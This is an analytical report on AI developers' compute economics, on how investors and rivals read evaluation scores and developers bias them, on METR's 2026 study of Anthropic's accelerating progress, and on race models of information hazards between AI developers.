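Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term computing power in the third quarter, at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts. Its computing costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. At the earlier ratio, it would have spent about $1.7 billion less, a rough estimate of the cost of ordering too little computing power, excluding lost sales.

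Anthropic could afford this spending, although the shortage cut into its margin. It would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter without a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. With the charge, it went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a loss, which headlines such as *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) linked to the compute spending.

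### The cost of ordering too much

Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations by 10 November, mostly for computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for much of the capacity whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice.

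The table compares the $70.7 billion with three possible levels of revenue over the same twelve months. The second and third come from Cape Fear Advisors.

| Revenue path | Revenue over twelve months | Obligations due per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No growth after the third quarter | $68 billion | $1.04 |
| Growth keeps slowing as sharply as it did in the third quarter | $82 billion | 87 cents |
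| Growth continues at 47% a quarter | $194 billion | 37 cents |

On the second path, revenue still rises, but the obligations leave only 13 cents of each dollar for salaries, sales and all other expenses. Anthropic could survive such a year because it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. A longer slump would be more dangerous. Anthropic might not have to pay some of the later obligations, since about $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or can be terminated, and it expects to pay nearly all of that part after September 2027.

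The rule for timing a product also applies to capacity. A developer should keep adding capacity as long as the chance of needing the next unit is above E / (E + L), where E is the cost of leaving that unit idle and L is the loss from not having it when it is needed. According to Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026, serving customers cost $2.4 billion and brought in $16.3 billion, or $6.80 of revenue per dollar spent. The developer therefore loses $1 for each dollar of capacity that sits idle, and $5.80 (the $6.80 of revenue minus the $1 cost) for each dollar of capacity that it needs but doesn't have. This makes the threshold 1/6.8, or 15%, so the developer should order some capacity that it will probably not need.

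If the developer can rent capacity later at twice the long-term price, a missing dollar of capacity costs only $1 extra, and the threshold rises to 50%. But a developer can't count on finding capacity to rent. When the research firm SemiAnalysis asked every small cloud provider it knew for a modest cluster of chips, other customers had already taken everything. SemiAnalysis thought that Anthropic, which added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February, would have added more with more computing power. The rule also treats an idle unit as a single loss, although a long contract can leave it idle for years.

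Through a programme called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic secures space in data centres early but delays ordering chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", which lets it postpone part of the forecast. Buildings and power take longest to arrange, and they remain useful whichever chips are installed. The 90-day notice period in the SpaceX agreements, which either side can use from early 2027, gives Anthropic similar flexibility, but it also means that SpaceX could withdraw the capacity when Anthropic most needs it.

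Suppliers run the same risk one step earlier. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* says that the chipmaker TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without a customer and could not keep it 80% busy, so TSMC has good reason not to build on an AI company's forecast alone. Forecasts still help buyers who share them. Supply Chain Dive reports that Dell's large customers are moving up the queue for servers by sharing their expected demand. This gives buyers a reason to exaggerate, so suppliers need to check how accurate those buyers' earlier forecasts were.

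### What investors take from evaluations

Wall Street investors study METR's chart closely for signs that the AI boom is slowing down or speeding up, according to a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. The article adds that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market.

A reporter's observation that investors read the chart is easy to believe, but the remark about the stock market would need evidence from share prices. A researcher could compare AI companies' share prices just before and after METR posts a result, subtracting the movement of the wider market. METR sometimes posts a result well after a model's release, which would help separate the reaction to the score from the reaction to the launch. However, there are few such dates, and other news often moves the same shares.

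Analysts' work on Anthropic is more direct evidence of what investors use, and much of it concerns capacity and customers. 22V Research (2026) estimated that Anthropic's computing power would grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade, and projected revenue from that capacity, taking demand as given. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted to know how much of the capacity for 2027 and 2028 was already under contract or construction. In one of its scores for Anthropic, PitchBook (2026) assumed that the company would keep its customers, but not that it would keep its lead on benchmarks.

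These projections still depend implicitly on capability, through their assumption about demand. If models stopped improving, customers would probably not use 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic effectively presented investors with a $40 trillion market, its estimate of the economic value that knowledge workers produced worldwide in 2025. How much of that work AI can take over depends on usable ability, which METR's chart does not measure.

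Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances. Share prices were falling around the world at the time, so the disclosure may not explain the whole change. Anthropic eventually sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at close to $1.5 trillion.

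The best evidence that model quality affected the valuation comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He writes that prediction markets implied a fall of only about 4% when the third-quarter revenue became known, because people already knew that Anthropic's models had gone through a period when users found them less useful in practice. Yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 still had the highest score on Epoch AI's capability index at the start of September, two months into the quarter in which the company's growth slowed sharply. An investor who treated the top score as a sign of faster sales would have been wrong. The shortage of computing power may also have held back sales, so the quarter doesn't show that scores are irrelevant.

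Business customers seem to judge models in a similar way. Futurum's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes a survey of 820 decision makers, whose leading measures of success were higher productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). The documented influence of evaluations on investors is therefore mostly indirect. Better models can bring in customers, and investors see the result in revenue.

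### Locating a rival from its public scores

Competitors read the same scores for a different purpose, which is to estimate how far behind or ahead they are. The simplest method divides the gap between two models by the rate at which the frontier is improving:

months behind = 12 × (gap in points / points gained per year)

A developer can overestimate its lead if it compares its own unreleased model with a rival's public one, which the rival may have finished months ago. Suppose the developer's newest internal model would score 168 on Epoch AI's index, and the rival's best public model scores 163. If scores rise 14 points a year, the public model is 4.3 months behind. But if the rival finished that model three months ago and has kept improving at the same pace, its internal models are now 3.5 points better, and the gap between the two developers is only 1.3 months.

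Measurement error can easily be as large as that gap. An error of two points in either score changes the estimate by 1.7 months. The index can also hide a rival's strengths, so a company that mainly sells coding tools should also compare coding results.

By Epoch AI's count, the median model to take the lead at the frontier keeps it for about seven weeks, and the frontier rises by about two index points in that time. Between seven and eleven such periods fit into the 12 to 18 months for which Anthropic books capacity. A developer's chip order therefore shouldn't depend on its having the best model when the chips arrive. It is safer to plan for a market share the company could keep while the lead changes hands several times.

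Customers can move quickly when a rival catches up. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose tenfold in under three months from early August 2026. Meta and Microsoft, which had spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology, were also pushing staff to use in-house tools.

### How long a new ability earns a premium

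Open-weight models limit prices. Anyone can download and run one, so many companies can offer it, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of the computing power. In Epoch AI's comparisons, the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. A lag of four months corresponds to nearly five points on Epoch AI's index, or one doubling of the time horizon at the pace the press reported in November.

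Suppose a developer charges $10 for a task that only its model can do, and an open-weight model will eventually do the same task for $2. Customers take time to adopt the new ability, so monthly sales grow by 2.5 million tasks each month until they level off at 10 million. The premium is the extra $8 per task that the developer collects before the cheaper model arrives.

| Months until the cheaper model arrives | Tasks sold by then | Total premium |
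|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 million | $60 million |
| 4 | 25 million | $200 million |
| 8 | 65 million | $520 million |

If the lag is four months, the cheaper model arrives just as sales peak. Doubling the lag to eight months multiplies the premium by 2.6, because sales are at their peak in all the added months. If the ability cost $300 million to develop, the premium would cover it with an eight-month lag but not a four-month one. Faster adoption would also help, since four months would bring in $320 million if sales started at 10 million tasks a month. A developer therefore has good reason to have the product ready on the day the model comes out, with enough computing power to serve everyone who wants it.

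The example makes the harsh assumption that the premium disappears at once. An open-weight model with the same index score may be worse at a particular job, and a company has to test it and rebuild its software before it can switch. The customers Anthropic had a year earlier also spend roughly nine times as much with it now, even after counting those who left, according to the Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

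The four-month limit also applies to each ability separately. A developer that keeps producing new abilities can keep charging a premium for the latest ones if customers want them, but many may not. A company that uses a model to sort invoices gains little from one that can do a week of research, so it has good reason to switch to a cheaper model once one is good enough.

Contracts can prolong the financial benefit of a lead. Kahn reports that Anthropic has tried to move business customers to multi-year deals that offer lower prices in return for a fixed minimum spend. These deals also partly offset the company's own obligations. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

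### Which scores companies publish

A developer's published scores also serve as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to outdo each other's time horizons, according to the New York Times article. A high score can attract customers, investors and staff, while rivals can quote a low one against the developer. Developers therefore have reason to report results from the benchmarks and test conditions that suit their models best, and to announce them when they compare well with competitors' results.

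Developers also have reasons to keep a good result quiet. Competitors who see a high score from an unreleased model learn that a difficult goal is within reach, and may speed up. Customers may also put off buying the current model. Secrecy is much less useful once the new model is on sale, which helps explain why developers publish so many scores on launch day.

A developer can bias its published scores just by choosing which honest results to report. Suppose it runs ten equally important benchmarks, each with a random error of about 3 points, and publishes the five on which its model did best relative to expectations. On average, the published scores will be 2.2 points too high. If every developer always did this, the trend would hardly change, because old and new scores would be too high by the same amount. But if the developer tested its next model on 20 benchmarks and again published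 the best five, the bias would grow to 3.6 points, and outsiders would overestimate its progress by 1.4 points.

This is small compared with a typical year's gain on an unsaturated benchmark, but it could decide which of two close rivals appears to lead. Differences in test conditions can have a larger effect, as the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's FrontierMath scores for o3 suggests.

Delayed releases bias a forecast in the other direction. Suppose a developer's internal models improve by 14 index points in a year, while the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grows from two months to four. Outsiders would see only ten months of progress that year, or 11.7 points. A rival who fits a line to the public scores would underestimate both the developer's current position and its rate of improvement. A developer that announces only record scores also hides its failures, so a rival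 can't tell whether a quiet period means a failed training run or a finished model waiting for release.

Forecasters can reduce these errors by relying on scores from independent testers who treat every model alike. When only the developer's figures are available, forecasters can list the benchmarks in each announcement and check which ones disappear. If the last model scored 97% on a missing benchmark, the developer probably dropped it because it was saturated. A disappointing result is the more likely explanation if the last model scored 60%, and a forecast based on the remaining scores is then probably too high.

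## What developers know before everyone else

When Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored well above trend in spring 2026, outside analysts could not check whether an unusually large training run explained the jump. Anthropic knew how much computing power it had used. It could also repeat any test, change the conditions, and see early results from the next models it was training. Outsiders usually get one set of scores on launch day and have to guess what caused them.

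People outside Anthropic couldn't even be sure there had been a jump. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cited outside estimates that put the model on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index. The jump appeared on Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably includes more internal benchmarks. Both results can be right, since the two indices combine different tests, but only Anthropic had the data to find out why they differed.

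Early access for outside evaluators narrows the gap a little. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its September release and tested it on five tasks. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. A developer that tests checkpoints throughout training may already have months of results when an outside evaluator starts.

### METR's study of Anthropic

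METR had far better access for a study of Anthropic that ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR wanted to know whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from using AI in research, and whether anything was likely to slow progress down again.

Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with records of training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and gains in algorithmic efficiency. METR also saw forecasts of a future model's metrics and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the study at length. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

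METR still depended on Anthropic for its evidence. The company withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore had to rely on Anthropic's measurements of them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

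METR used scores on Anthropic's index to estimate that progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic was using more compute than before, but METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

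That range is wider than the statistical interval because the interval, according to Brinsa, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and takes the choice of models as given. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The scale of a capability index is partly a convention, so more testing on the same benchmarks would not fully remove this uncertainty.

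### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in its technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that its own figure, 1.9, was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small. Over a year it amounts to 2.4 months of progress at the old pace, and 1.7 is well within METR's interval.

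The unreleased models mattered more for deciding what kind of change had taken place, because one model's score isn't enough to tell a one-time jump from a faster pace. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year, and a new model scores 5 points above the trend. The index should rise by another 10 points over the next year if one unusually large training run caused the jump, but by 19 if the pace has risen to 1.9 times the old rate.

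Mowshowitz writes that, based on public models alone, people could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. He had always doubted this, but thought it a valid reading of the public data. The scores of the later internal models made it much harder to defend. The Indian Express reports that the earliest of those models finished training in July, so Anthropic had at least part of this evidence more than three months before METR published its study on 5 November.

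METR dated each model by when it became available to most Anthropic employees, so that released and unreleased models could share one timeline. When progress is faster, more of it happens between that date and a public release, before the public can see it. The table gives this unseen progress in months at Anthropic's earlier pace, using METR's central estimate and both ends of its range.

| Wait before release | Old pace | 1.3 times | 1.9 times | 3 times |
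|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 4 months | 4 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 12 |
| 6 months | 6 | 7.8 | 11.4 | 18 |

Anthropic could therefore keep the same release schedule and still move further ahead of what the public can test. With progress at 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have to cut a four-month wait before release to about two months to keep the gap from growing.

### The August risk report

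Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Whether the speed-up is slightly under or over twofold therefore has practical consequences.

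In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

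According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so the problem was mainly what it left out. A government official who read "not yet" had no reason to think that the company might already have passed the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it, based on her reading of the full study and the company's policy.

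Outside reviewers can also correct ordinary mistakes. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. One answer can matter when a survey used as evidence about a safety threshold is small, and METR recommended a larger sample. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took into account the revisions Anthropic was expected to make, METR had no remaining objection to how the report presented the available evidence.

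### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Anthropic's index measures tasks with easily checked answers, and progress on work that requires judgement may be slower. METR also noted that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. The 1.9 figure is therefore good evidence about well-specified tasks, but it doesn't establish how much faster usable ability is growing.

The estimated speed-up also depends on the comparison period. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, so part of the apparent acceleration may have been a return to normal. If the company's normal pace was 25% faster than the one METR measured, a speed-up of 1.9 becomes about 1.5. A forecaster who only wants to predict Anthropic's next model can use the recent slope and doesn't need a baseline. But the baseline affects claims that the pace has doubled, and therefore whether a threshold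 defined in terms of past progress has been met.

METR was less certain about the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If progress was twice as fast as before and the causes simply add up, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher told it that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

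The staff's own estimates were much more dramatic. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive in October. According to The Indian Express, that was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into their answers.

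AI can make individuals 12 times faster while making the company only twice as fast. If 45% of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs and on other steps that AI can't shorten, and everything else becomes 12 times faster, the whole project takes about half as long. Even if the other work took no time at all, the project would be only 2.2 times faster. An insider who relied on personal experience could therefore badly overestimate the company's progress, despite having better information than any outsider.

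The cause of the new pace matters for a forecast because it determines whether the pace is likely to last. A burst of hiring can raise the pace once, while AI assistance may raise it again each time the models improve. METR saw no evidence of a shortage of data, computing power or ideas that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail.

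Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands relative to its safety policy. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive information. Readers could better judge how much of the acceleration depends on the choice of data if the analysis gave separate growth rates for released and unreleased models, and for benchmarks chosen before those models existed.

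### How close outsiders came

Some people outside Anthropic had tried to estimate the speed-up from public information. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR reasoned that returns to research tend to diminish and that progress depends heavily on computing power.

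Kwa (2026) derived a higher estimate from a single statistic. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, assumed that code quality had not changed and applied several standard economic models of how coding contributes to research. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

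Kwa's figure describes researchers' output, which can double without doubling the growth of a model's abilities. It therefore doesn't confirm METR's estimate, although it turned out to be a better warning than a forecast of little change. The public record in the summer of 2026 was consistent with both views. Even an outsider who had guessed correctly would have struggled to persuade anyone to act, because people could not tell the correct estimate from the wrong ones.

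### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Developers also differ in their access to shared tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private model versions on Chatbot Arena, the website where users compare two models' answers, before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard.

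A company can benefit from luck if it tests many versions of a model and keeps the one that scores highest. If 27 equally good versions each have a random error of 10 rating points, the top score will be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of comparisons, but it could still move a model past close rivals. A small developer that submits one version doesn't get this advantage.

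LMArena, the organisation that ran the site, objected that the versions might differ in quality, so choosing the best one could give users a better model. It also said that every developer could test models privately, and that it published scores only for released models. The objection is partly right. If real differences between versions are as large as the random error, the best of 27 will appear 28 points above average, and about half of that lead will be real. Votes collected after release would gradually remove the other half.

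The developer keeps what it learned during testing, regardless of those votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Chatbot Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related automated test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that the data can be valuable for training, but not how much any company's ranking improved, because the test wasn't run on Chatbot Arena itself.

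Meta first appeared near the top of the LMArena leaderboard with an experimental model tuned for conversation. The version the public could download ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its rules. The first score would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge how quickly open-weight models were catching up.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

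FrontierMath, a benchmark whose questions were supposed to be secret, raised a similar problem. OpenAI had paid Epoch AI to create it and could see most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI published the benchmark in November 2024, but its contract prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time OpenAI announced o3 and its record score on the benchmark that December. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who had funded the benchmark.

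Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open. It said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's result was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own evaluation. Epoch AI later measured a lower score for o3, but this does not prove that OpenAI trained on the answers, because the test conditions also differed.

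Access to a benchmark's problems can help a developer even if it never trains on them. The developer can test each new version privately and learn which methods work on hard mathematics, while rivals have to arrange a test with the benchmark's owner. It can also choose when to announce a result. Each private test makes the final score slightly less reliable, because the developer may end up choosing a version that happens to suit these particular problems.

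A held-out set offers some protection, because a much higher score on the problems the developer has seen than on the rest would suggest that seeing them gave the model an unfair advantage. But with 50 held-out problems, 250 others and a score of about 25%, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of 13 percentage points. The comparison could reveal that a developer had trained heavily on the answers, but it probably wouldn't reveal a modest advantage.

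### Who gains and who loses

Developers gain most because they can use an internal model as well as see its scores, as Anthropic's staff did. They can also give a model far more computing power than a customer would normally buy. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz, puts the difference at something like 10,000 times. That figure is loose, but even a customer with the same model would probably not see everything it can do.

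Employees learn early whether their company is pulling ahead, which helps them decide whether to stay and how much of their savings to keep in its shares. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, outside investors had METR's headline figure but not most of the evidence behind it. The financial value of the missing evidence is hard to estimate, because Anthropic's sales growth slowed sharply in the third quarter even as its internal models improved.

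A business partner with early access to a model can rebuild its product before the launch. Other customers may spend four months working around a weakness that the developer knows its next model will fix in two months. They may also sign a one-year contract just before a better model appears. Developers could reduce these losses without revealing evaluation scores, for example by letting customers move to a newer model under the same contract.

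Smaller developers have to choose their research without knowing which methods have produced the latest gains. They also have fewer versions to test and less user data to learn from. Their disadvantage is smaller on benchmarks that apply equally to every company. A public release soon lets them measure how far behind they are, but not how far the leading developer has moved in the meantime.

For governments, the delay affects safety as well as money. Rodriguez points out that if each model helps to build the next one sooner, there is less time to check that a model is safe before it starts that work. A government that learns of a model four months after its developer began using it, and needs another six months to respond, is ten months behind. At 1.9 times the old pace, those ten months bring as much progress as 19 months did before.

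Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena METR's full report and Anthropic's own information. That would give lawmakers more evidence than the public has, but only about one company and up to one date. Anthropic has also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. If those evaluators saw new results as they arrived and could alert officials before a release, governments would no longer have to wait for a report like the one METR spent eleven weeks preparing.

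## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

A developer that learns its rivals are close behind may cut its safety testing to stay in front. If it learns that it is well ahead, it can take more care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) compared these effects using a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, and concluded that the danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities. If so, evaluation results are an information hazard, meaning true information that creates a risk when it becomes known.

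In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions do not affect these probabilities.

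A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

### Why a small lead is dangerous

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. The laggard would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the laggard. The two options are equally good when

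s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ / e

This is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without letting the laggard overtake it, and choosing a lower level would add risk for no benefit. Once the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. The laggard values the leader's success half as much as its own, so staying behind is worth 0.2 to it. It could win with a safety of just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing by doing so. If the leader chose 0.6, the laggard could win with a safety of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get from staying behind.

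| Lead | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 20% |

A lead of 0.2 means that the trailing developer could close the gap by giving up a fifth of all possible precautions. Nobody knows how many months of progress or points on a capability index that represents. The model can therefore show whether a change in the lead raises or lowers the risk, but not the probability of disaster for any real pair of developers.

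### Unknown, private and public capabilities

To compare levels of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. When μ is large, differences in skill matter more than cutting corners. With two teams, the winning team's safety (maximum 1) is as follows.

| What teams know | Winner's safety |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | μ / 2e |
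| Only their own capability | c / (1 + e) |
| Both capabilities | Δ / e |

The top row comes from weighing a small cut in safety against the extra chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut also lowers the team's payoff by ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s is μ/(2e).

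Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster.

| Enmity | μ | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Public information is more dangerous than private information in two of these examples and safer in the other. The paper's summary that danger grows with knowledge is too broad, as the paper itself acknowledges when discussing low enmity. With private information, a team takes risks when its own capability is low, so the winner takes risks only if both teams are weak. With public information, the teams only have to be close in capability. When μ is large, they are much more likely to be close than to both be weak.

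Ignorance is always the safest case in this model. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to reality, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers that now test every new model are closer to the private or public case. There are also more than two such developers. When enmity and μ are both 1, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk under public information from 67% to 83%.

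### When a lead does not guarantee victory

In this model, the smallest advantage in score wins the race with certainty. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax that assumption. Their players are states developing a dangerous military technology, although a version called *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* applied the same model to AI. The chance that a state wins is

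P(win) = σ(m × lead in score)

Here σ is the S-shaped function used for benchmark scores, and m is the decisiveness of the contest. When m is 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 in score gives a 60% chance of winning when m is 2, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As m grows without limit, the contest approaches the one that Armstrong and colleagues described.

Decisiveness (m) sets the reward for cutting corners. If two rivals have equal scores and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when m is 2, but to 88% when m is 20. For two rivals who have an enmity of 1 and know each other's capabilities, solving the equations gives these chances of disaster.

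| Decisiveness | Capability lead of 0.2 | Capability lead of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 9% |
| 4 | 48% | 25% |
| 10 | 76% | 35% |
| No limit | 80% | 20% |

At low decisiveness, neither pair has much reason to take risks, and the close rivals are slightly safer. At higher decisiveness, the close rivals become much more dangerous because a small sacrifice of safety can decide the race. The distant pair is riskier at a decisiveness of 10 than in the limit, because at 10 a laggard that sacrifices safety still has some chance of winning.

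Revealing capabilities can therefore calm rivals who learn that they are far apart and alarm those who learn that they are close. The overall effect depends on how decisive the race is. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that private information was more dangerous when decisiveness (m) was below 6, and public information was more dangerous when it was above 6. When capabilities are private, a weak state can't tell whether it is hopelessly behind, so it keeps taking risks. When they are public, even close rivals quickly choose more safety as the race becomes less decisive.

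The information hazard in that example may be small. At the same enmity and μ, but with a perfectly decisive contest, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas again give the same chance of disaster, 49%, under private and public information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's system can cause a disaster too. Each side then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. If the two sides contribute equally to the risk, their enmity is 0.9 and neither knows its own or its rival's capability, they choose 55% as much safety as they would if only the winner's precautions mattered. This version of the race seems closer to AI development, where several companies run powerful models at the same time.

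Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, decisiveness is probably low when researchers have to search among many ideas, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. They also expect states to believe that a race is decisive when progress seems fast and predictable. If so, reliable capability forecasts could make the race more dangerous even without revealing who is ahead, by convincing developers that more effort will reliably win it. But the lead in AI has changed hands every few weeks, and companies that lost it have stayed in business, so the race so far looks less like a contest for one final prize than either model assumes.

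### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical races. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and knew that the Soviet Union had only four. Accurate public information might have calmed this race, since the United States was in fact far ahead.

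But after learning the truth, the United States still went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The mistaken estimate can help explain how the build-up began, but not why it continued for so long. Military planners, domestic politics and fear of future Soviet production may all have contributed.

Sputnik, the first satellite, illustrates the opposite danger. Its launch in October 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was ahead in a close race, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. The United States reached orbit four months later. But Sputnik was a working product as well as information, so it doesn't show how the United States would have reacted to a test result alone.

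These cases help explain the model but are weak evidence for it. The researchers chose them as illustrations, and the races differed in much more than what the rivals knew. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

### When the gap is closing or growing

Both models use fixed capabilities rather than trajectories, so they can't distinguish a rival who is catching up from one who is falling behind. The following extension is an inference from Armstrong and colleagues' formula, and neither paper tests it.

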